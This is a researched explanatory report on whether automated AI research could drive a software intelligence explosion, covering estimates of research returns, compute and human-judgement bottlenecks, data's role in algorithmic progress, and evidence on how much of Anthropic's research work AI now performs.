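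Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the same 1.4 and reaches a final estimate above the threshold.

| Adjustment | Running estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
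| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Laboratories can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger scales | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the remaining improvements before full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is a median for r_L, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought calls the estimates speculative, and the adjustment for fixed compute can reverse the conclusion by itself. For this adjustment, Forethought cuts the estimate by only a quarter, arguing that the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories haven't been able to run many more of these experiments than before, and extra compute can't explain much of their past progress.

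But Forethought's own simulation gives labour and compute equal weights. Halving the estimate at that step, with the other adjustments unchanged, would give an r_L of 0.8. Cutting it to a third, as Ho and Whitfill do, would give 0.5. The published evidence is therefore consistent with r_L being above or below the threshold, and the answer depends mostly on how much past progress came from having more compute for experiments.

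### How fast software could improve

Forethought uses these figures to simulate a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour with the same amount of compute. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one.

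The simulation starts with a sudden increase in the speed of software progress, which Forethought puts at a median of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress only 2.8 times because they duplicate one another's work. Making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies the speed by a further 5.5, for a total of about 15 times. Surveys and interviews of AI researchers suggest increases of 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

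This initial jump accounts for nearly all of the headline result. Forethought assumes that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so compressing three years into one through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under Forethought's distribution, the initial jump has a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17% chance of exceeding twentyfold, which would give ten years of progress in one. In the simulation, the chances of three and ten years of progress in one are 57% and 18%. The one-year forecast would therefore be about the same if progress never accelerated after the jump.

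The evidence for the jump is therefore more important than the evidence for r, but it is weak. Replying to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. Forethought itself says that readers should trust at most one significant figure.

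Software also can't improve forever. Forethought estimates that a person learns with about 10^24 operations over a lifetime and supposes the first fully automated researcher would need 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. Forethought thinks better data and learning methods could go much further, and puts the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Even the low end is far beyond the largest gain Epoch AI has documented, which is about a hundredfold over three years.

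Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly makes the easy optimisations and then has to wait for progress elsewhere.

### What a head start would be worth

The threshold matters more for who leads. Suppose two laboratories have the same number of chips and both automate their research completely, but one has algorithms twice as good. If neither learns from the other, both follow the same path, and the follower reaches each level a fixed number of months after the leader. The leader's advantage is the progress it makes in those months, which shrinks if progress is slowing down and grows if progress is speeding up.

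The table shows how the leader's advantage changes as the follower improves. It uses Forethought's median value for duplicated work, which implies that doubling research labour speeds up progress by 23%.

| Follower's improvement since automation | r_L = 0.6 | r_L = 1 | r_L = 1.2 | r_L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 10× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.2× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 1.3× | 2× | 2.4× | 7.1× |

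At Forethought's median of 1.2, the lead widens slowly. A small advantage would become decisive only with a value near the top of the published range.

For algorithms to matter more than hardware, r_L has to be well above the threshold of 1. Doubling a laboratory's chips doubles its research effort, which speeds up its progress by about 52%. At an r_L of 1.2, doubling the quality of its algorithms speeds up progress by only about 3.5%, because most of the benefit of the extra researchers goes to overcoming the growing difficulty of research. A laboratory with half its rival's chips would therefore need algorithms about 4,000 times as good to keep improving at the same pace. If r_L were 3, it would need algorithms eight times as good.

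Being first to automate could be worth much more than having slightly better algorithms. Forethought assumes that software currently doubles every three months, measuring all improvements by the number of extra researchers they are worth. An eightfold speedup would shorten that to about 11 days. A laboratory that automated six months before a rival with the same chips would complete 16 doublings while the rival completed two. This calculation assumes that automation arrives all at once. If AI took over research gradually, the leading laboratory would have a smaller advantage because it would never be six months ahead on the whole speedup.

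Shared ideas would also loosen the hold of compute. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold for accelerating progress together when none would cross it alone. Suppose each of two similar laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 from its own research and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. The combined ratio is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates in both. But if one laboratory gains an advantage, that advantage shrinks because the other keeps copying it. Software could then improve explosively without any laboratory keeping a lead.

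### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues use recent data to test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply r by the effect of better algorithms on capability and by the effect of greater capability on research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They use their own estimate of about 1 for r and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. They compare models' scores with their training compute and find that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

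They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and sixteen gains of 9% compound to about four. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

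Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the staff's own estimates. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers, and a twofold gain is about 4% a point. Research also needs compute, so faster engineers raise research effort by less than they raise their own output. If labour has a weight of one third, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises effort by only about 3% a point.

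The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an estimate that covers only the main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that later techniques add another threefold gain, and one recent estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year. At that rate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate but still above the gains in METR's survey. Spending on AI researchers could instead raise the threshold. OpenAI has rapidly increased its internal coding inference, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r.

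Another doubt is whether better algorithms are as good as more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs and about 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries may help only laboratories that have enough chips to use them. In an extreme case, better algorithms would soon stop helping a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. Automated researchers with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

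The calculation suggests that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in the period it covers. It is a weaker guide to the next few years, because the gain per point appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Revenue brings compute back in

The 15% threshold leaves out the chips a laboratory can buy with revenue from its better models. Cunningham and colleagues take their treatment of this wider loop from an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek.

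Extra revenue can pay for larger training runs, which improve models even if algorithms stay the same. It can also pay for more experiments and more automated researchers, which improve the algorithms. The laboratory adds the strength of these two effects to that of the software loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. New chips could therefore help make the acceleration self-sustaining even if software alone never would.

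At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so revenue would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If compute has a weight of 0.7 in research and each extra 1% of revenue buys 1% more chips, each point on the index would have to raise revenue by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year, and the 16-point rise took more than a year, so revenue has grown by at least 7% a point.

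This comparison overstates the loop's strength. Some of the revenue growth came from customers who were still catching up with older models, and investors pay for many of the chips regardless of what the models earn. Chip factories and power companies can't expand as quickly as demand, so part of any extra spending raises prices instead of buying more compute. If the total had been above 1 for long, growth in compute should also have sped up. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown steadily, by four to five times a year since 2010, although the data after 2024 are poor.

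The two loops also run at different speeds. A laboratory can start using a better algorithm within days, but Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or more ahead. For roughly the first year after automation, a laboratory would rely mostly on chips it had already ordered, and better software could open a gap between laboratories with similar hardware. After that, the laboratory with the better models would have more money for chips, so its lead in software would become a lead in compute as well.

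## The case that human judgement or data would stay scarce

The arguments for compute and for better software both assume AI systems that can do everything a researcher does, but some economists and AI researchers expect people to keep doing part of the work for a long time. They argue that as AI takes over the rest, the part only people can do becomes more valuable, so a laboratory with plenty of chips would need good researchers even more than before. A related argument is that if models improve mainly because people keep making better training data, progress would still depend on those people, even with more chips and better algorithms.

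### Weak links

The argument that human judgement would stay scarce comes from the economics of growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". He calls such tasks weak links. Output depends on the whole chain of tasks, so a huge improvement in one adds little if the others don't improve. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks.

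Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on total economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to the history of the American economy. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, they attribute around half of past growth to automation. They find that AI may eventually produce explosive growth, but that weak links would delay it by about 75 years.

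Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario of the work it discusses. Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30% by then, because he expects automation to come much earlier.

A figure for the whole economy is also a poor guide to AI research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A new cancer drug has to go through trials in patients, whereas nearly all AI research happens on computers. AI research therefore probably has fewer bottlenecks than medicine, and far fewer than an economy that includes nursing and construction. The question is whether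 a few bottlenecks would remain and how much they would slow the rest of the research.

### A ceiling set by the tasks left to people

Tadepalli's model, which gave the threshold for full automation, can answer the second part. It treats research tasks as complements, so the ones left to people limit the total. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research effort can still never exceed

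H · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where H is the human staff (Tadepalli writes it as L). The σ here is the one between research tasks, not the one between research labour and experimental compute in Whitfill and Wu's equation.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks. The staff hand those over and spend all their time on the other half, so they do twice as much of each. If research needed every task in fixed proportions (σ = 0), total effort would at most double. If tasks can partly stand in for one another, abundant automated work makes up for some of the missing human work. Running many more analyses, for example, might compensate for somewhat less careful planning. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 5.9 times the effort of the human staff alone.

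| σ between research tasks | AI does 25% of tasks | AI does 50% | AI does 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3× | 2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 4× | 100× |
| 0.61 | 2.1× | 5.9× | 370× |
| 0.83 | 5.4× | 59× | 760,000× |

These values of σ span the range that Tadepalli considers, and the ceiling at 90% varies by a factor of 76,000 across that range. He says nobody has estimated σ between research tasks. The 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy, which draws on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour.

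In the same formula, 1% more human staff adds 0.5% to research effort when half the tasks are automated and there is one automated researcher per human. It adds 0.81% with ten automated researchers per human, and 0.95% with a hundred. Adding chips to run more automated researchers therefore makes human talent a tighter limit on research, provided that AI can do no more kinds of work than before.

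The result changes if AI learns to do more of the tasks. The next table varies the share of tasks that automated researchers can do, while keeping a hundred of them for every human and σ at 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort (human staff alone = 1) | Gain from 1% more human staff | Contribution of one more person (before automation = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
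| 50% | 5.5 | 0.95% | 5.2 |
| 90% | 68 | 0.34% | 23 |
| 95% | 91 | 0.13% | 12 |
| 99% | 101 | 0.01% | 1 |

When 50% of the work is automated, people limit progress and more AI labour is almost useless. At 90%, the laboratory gains more from 1% extra AI labour than from 1% extra staff, yet each additional person contributes 23 times as much as before automation. The laboratory would therefore pay a good researcher far more than it does now. At 99%, an additional person is worth only as much as one automated copy. Under this model, talent scarcity is a stage on the way to full automation, and it could be severe. How long it lasts depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks.

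### How fast the human share is shrinking

Tadepalli tries to estimate this by asking whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. He finds that AI has to improve fast enough in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a unit of inference compute supplies on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more AI labour for the same tasks, and human labour on the remaining tasks limits progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour becomes the limit.

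He expresses both as returns, like the r in the research equation. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and efficiency returns are the same measure for the supply of AI labour. Acceleration requires both to exceed 1.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks that records which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share AI can do from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimates how research hours are spread between short and long tasks from how long skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks. In his fit, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

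METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs. He excludes the part from bigger runs because he holds compute fixed. The number of staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the human ceiling about elevenfold.

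He estimates efficiency returns at only 1.07. His main source is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. For models that anyone can download, that compute has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates of progress based on training, one of which is only about 9% a year.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability because it depends on the ranges he chose.

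These results count against the view that people would stay scarce. The capability condition failed in only about one draw in seven. In most of the others, AI took over human tasks fast enough that the supply of AI labour, which depends on chips and algorithms, was the tighter limit.

The estimate is fragile, though. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. When Tadepalli fits the spread of task lengths from one hour upwards instead of from four, capability returns fall to about 1.4. If he also assumes that research tasks can't replace one another at all, returns fall to about 0.54, and people hold back progress after all. Both assumptions are within the ranges he gives.

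The assumption about task length is a more serious problem. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Much of what senior researchers do is quick but has none of those features. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide which of two projects to drop, and an AI system that can write software for days might still make a worse choice. If a tenth of research were hard for AI for reasons other than how long it takes, longer horizons wouldn't automate it, and the ceiling would stay at 370 times the human staff.

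Even then, a 370-fold rise in effort would initially make progress about 19 times as fast if λ, the penalty for working in parallel, is 0.5. People would have to keep far more than a tenth of AI research to hold it near its present speed. If they kept half the tasks, the same calculation gives a speedup of about 2.4 times.

Tadepalli leaves out both training compute and experimental compute, so a shortage of chips for either could stop the acceleration before the need for human work did. His model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain with people.

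### Low-hanging fruit

A different model gives a reason why AI labour could keep running out of useful things to do. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), both at METR, compare improving an algorithm with picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, slowly. AI agents pick fast and cheaply but reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

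h · e^(−(m+n)) + (1−h) · e^(−m)

where m is the picking that people have done and n is the picking that agents have done. More work by agents shrinks only the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples. On an untouched tree, they leave 40% however long they work. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, agents can cut the remainder from 50% to 20%. They pick fewer apples than on the untouched tree, but fewer are left at the end. Running the agents again then adds nothing, while people can keep removing the same proportion of what is left for each unit of effort. The formula for research labour may therefore mislead, because it adds up copies, and two agents may not be worth two weeks of an expert's time even if one is worth a week.

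In the model, a laboratory should spend on agents first, until another dollar spent on them would find no more apples than a dollar spent on human researchers, and then spend every further dollar on the researchers. Suppose a dollar spent on agents finds the apples they can reach ten times as fast as a dollar spent on researchers. The laboratory should stop spending on agents once they have picked about 93% of those apples. If agents then become ten times cheaper but can reach no higher, the best amount to spend on them falls by about four fifths. Compute's share of the research budget would then shrink as AI became cheaper, though the model leaves out the chips that experiments use.

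Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to cause a one-time jump in progress, after which improvement returns to the human pace until a stronger model can make discoveries that earlier models couldn't. Standard models of automated research instead predict a lasting acceleration. The jumps might be hard to see from outside, because companies release models often and human discoveries bring new improvements within reach of existing models.

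Some public evidence fits this view. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. People contributed the deeper ideas, such as Muon, a new method for updating the network during training that cut the time by 21%. Two of the improvements credited to AI gained about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow code with faster library calls. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an agent work on his own small training program for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by 11%. He had missed all of them but said they weren't ground-breaking research.

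The evidence dates from early 2026, and agents have since improved. *TasteVal* (2026), which introduces a test of research judgement, cites later work in which agents were nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on optimisation problems near the frontier. Cunningham and Shetty also show how the jumps could turn into an acceleration. If each generation's discoveries make the next more capable, and many discoveries lie just beyond what agents can now make, agents could keep improving without human help. If capability is measured by METR's time horizon, each doubling would have to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant, when chips may limit how much of it a laboratory can run.

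Nobody knows how the remaining discoveries are distributed across areas of research. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that easy ones are plentiful where testing is cheap, such as in the prompts and tools around a model. They think agents can't make most of the remaining gains in the main training run, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. If so, people would stay scarce longest in the part of research that uses the most chips.

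### Research taste

The human skill mentioned most often in this debate is research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and to judge what the results mean. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as their example of why human labour might become a bottleneck, though either side could cite that clause.

Research taste can be worth more when chips are plentiful. If one idea in fifty turns out to matter, a laboratory that runs 100 large experiments a year would find two good ideas by picking at random. If better judgement raised its success rate to one in ten, it would find ten, and a rival picking at random would need five times as many chips to match it. The advantage grows as the laboratory gets more chips. Compute could limit how fast both laboratories move, while taste determines which one leads.

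Some evidence suggests that a laboratory can't improve its research taste by running more copies of the same model. *rTaste* (2026) asks AI models, both as a single researcher and as a research team, to propose five cheap experiments that would give an early test of an idea. On average, the team's proposals aren't measurably better. If this holds for larger experiments, the hundreds of thousands of automated researchers in the compute argument would share one model's judgement. Laboratories also seem reluctant to hand research decisions over to AI. *rTaste* cites METR's assessment of four frontier companies, which found no sign that they let agents choose the research agenda or decide budgets.

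The best reply is that AI judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the models released in 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly next to human ones. Such ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because people often judge a proposal before anyone has carried it out, and *rTaste* notes that their opinions can change afterwards.

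*TasteVal* tries to avoid this problem by measuring taste in terms of compute. It gives models eight research problems that its developers wrote from scratch, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model proposes experiments, a separate system codes them, and the score depends on how efficiently the model uses its compute budget compared with human experts. The experts include people who have recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two attempt each problem under the same limits on compute and time. By this measure, a laboratory whose AI is half as efficient as the experts needs about twice the experimental compute for the same progress. But the eight problems test only how well a model chooses and interprets experiments, not whether it can decide which problem a laboratory should work on for the next year.

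If AI systems surpass the best human researchers at choosing research directions, taste would become a reason to expect faster progress. Tadepalli concedes that his model can't represent this properly, because it treats an AI that chooses directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task. In other forecasts, superhuman taste plays a large part in accelerating progress. People who expect taste to stay scarce therefore have to show that AI would be slow to learn it, not just that it matters.

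### Data as a hidden part of algorithmic progress

Data could stay scarce even if AI matched every human researcher. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency count all improvement not explained by growth in training compute, including gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge claims that data accounts for a large part of algorithmic progress. He says that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, is vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their designs and training methods are practically identical. He credits the improvement almost entirely to more data that is much closer to the tasks people care about. Much of that data takes skilled work to make. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to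 write questions and worked answers, and they build replicas of websites and software in which models practise tasks by trial and error.

Millidge describes his evidence as "just vibes" from experience in the field. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small version of that experiment, which crossed public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

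This supports the direction of Millidge's claim but is weak evidence about the size of the effect at the frontier. Using the newest recipe and data together improves efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over the six years. The usual estimate of threefold a year would give more than 700-fold, so the experiment misses most of the progress it was meant to explain. Its models were tiny, and small models probably benefit more from clean data than large ones, which have room to learn from messier text. Many of the important changes to model design also made much larger training runs possible, which the experiment couldn't measure.

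The returns to research in the software loop depend on whether automated researchers can produce the better data. In the experiment, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gains on a logarithmic scale. If that share held at the frontier and automated researchers could produce none of the better data, the returns would fall from Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1 to about a third. If automated researchers could produce all of it, the estimate wouldn't change.

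The better data in this experiment came mostly from filtering web pages more cleverly, which is research work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could do this work by trying many filters and training a model on each result. That would turn a shortage of good data into a need for more experimental compute. The gains would eventually run out, because the stock of web pages is finite and filtering can improve it only so much.

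Expert-made data is harder to automate, but spending suggests that it isn't yet the main limit. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the companies that sell it, at about $1 billion each, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. By the cost-share rule, laboratories expected 1% more bought data to add much less to progress than 1% more compute would. The comparison leaves out data staff and the compute used to generate synthetic data, so data's share is larger than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI systems could help design practice environments, which would make this kind of data easier to supply.

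Some kinds of data would be harder to replace than others. AI can check whether code runs or a training method uses less compute, so it can generate its own practice material for AI research. It has no such quick check for whether a treatment plan was wise or a negotiation went well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while a lack of data held back broad ones, so a laboratory with automated researchers could still need doctors and lawyers to teach its models their work.

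## How much research work AI now does

All three arguments depend on how much of a researcher's job AI can do. The best evidence up to late 2026 comes from inside Anthropic. AI takes part in nearly all of the company's research, though people still direct it, and Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. AI already substitutes for some research labour, but it is unclear how much of the speed-up comes from AI and whether the work people still do will slow the rest.

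### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale's levels.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, works out what to do, tests a solution and deploys it with no human involved | 0% |
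| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than that, or nothing | under 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives only a total of more than 90% for "collaborates" and above, so the AL3 figure comes from subtraction.

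A person still has to set each task that Claude leads and check the result, so leading 26% of the work doesn't mean replacing 26% of the staff. Suppose the shares measure working time. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, and collaborating halves the time on AL3 tasks, a researcher gets through about 2.4 times as much work. If supervising takes half the old time and collaborating saves only a fifth, the researcher gets through about 1.4 times as much. In both cases, more than half of the saved time comes from AL3 work, which the 26% figure leaves out.

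Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. An AI rater that scored too generously would inflate both the February and August figures, so the increase is more believable than either figure. Written records also favour work that leaves more text, such as code and experiment logs, over work like a senior researcher's decision to drop a project, which may take up one line in a chat.

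CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so 30,000 agents running continuously work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, or about 24 times Anthropic's workforce of 5,300. On average, an hour of agent time must be worth less than an hour of a researcher's time, or the company would be moving much faster than it is. But the figure shows how easily chips can supply hours of work.

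### From more code to more research

AI has advanced furthest in the coding part of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same work, report that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output. Suppose that researchers used to split their time equally between code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If σ between the two is 1, they keep splitting their time equally. They then produce eight times the code and the same amount of everything else, and their research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

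Kwa found that other values of σ barely change the answer, which ranges from 2.75 to 2.91, with the ends at σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. The same model shows what researchers would be doing in each case.

| σ between coding and other research work | Share of time now spent on code | How much faster AI makes coding | Gain in research output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 17% | 23× | 2.75× |
| 1 | 50% | 8× | 2.83× |
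| 2 | 83% | 4.8× | 2.91× |

The gain is similar in every row, but the rows differ in how much further AI could raise researchers' output. In the first row, AI has made coding so fast that researchers spend most of their time on other work, and their capacity for that work now limits them. In the last row, they have moved towards the work that AI speeds up, so AI can keep making them more productive. A company could show which row applies by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after adopting coding agents.

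Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. It would fall further, to 2, if models write twice as many lines for the same function, because the eightfold increase in code would really be fourfold. The share of time a researcher spent on code before using AI matters even more. For someone who spent a quarter of the week on code, an eightfold increase in code raises research output only about 1.7 times. Any gain on tasks other than code, which Kwa assumes is zero, would raise the estimate.

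People also have to check what the agents write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which is computer engineers' version of the weak-links argument.

METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions by recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. This is evidence against using benchmark scores to measure useful work. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's eightfold figure, which counts only code that the company accepted.

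AI's research skills are uneven in other ways too. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem but do badly on complex debugging. A laboratory that gives AI all its optimisation work still needs people to find out why a training run went wrong.

These measures miss what Burtsev calls "operational closure", the fraction of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next model. An autonomous system has low closure if its results fail evaluation, can't be run safely or never reach a later model. Closure can be high even in a laboratory where people are involved at every stage, if they evaluate and absorb AI's work efficiently. So a laboratory could move from AL3 to AL4 in every part of its research and speed up very little if people then had to redo much of the work.

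### Timing people and asking them

The cleanest way to measure what AI adds is to time people with and without it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In a February update, METR (2026) reported that in a later trial, developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals for both later estimates include no effect.

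These later results probably understate the gain. People who rely on AI are reluctant to work without it, so the trial may be missing the developers and tasks that AI helps most. METR says the true speed-up could be much higher among them. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, so controlled trials may stop working as AI takes over more of the job.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's judgement, which is poor. METR (2026) reports that people had overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. METR still thinks surveys are useful because they are cheap and companies can run them internally. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor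 of only 1.4 to 2.

Value rises less than speed because, when tasks take less time, people do more tasks that weren't worth doing before. Someone who finishes three tasks in the time that one used to take, but values each of the two extra tasks at a quarter of the first, is three times as fast and produces 1.5 times the value. Value is the better measure for judging whether AI can replace researchers.

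Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, and their estimates are rising fast. In April 2026 they estimated a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had answered informal Slack polls with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

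METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and said that calibrated answers were difficult to get at all. It also argued, rightly in hindsight, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity wouldn't give the speed of the whole laboratory, and people disagree widely about how to convert one into the other. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, is very sceptical of that estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses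 that making each researcher about five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace.

### Whether the models are improving faster

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside check so far. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal benchmark scores, training records and data on spending by AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

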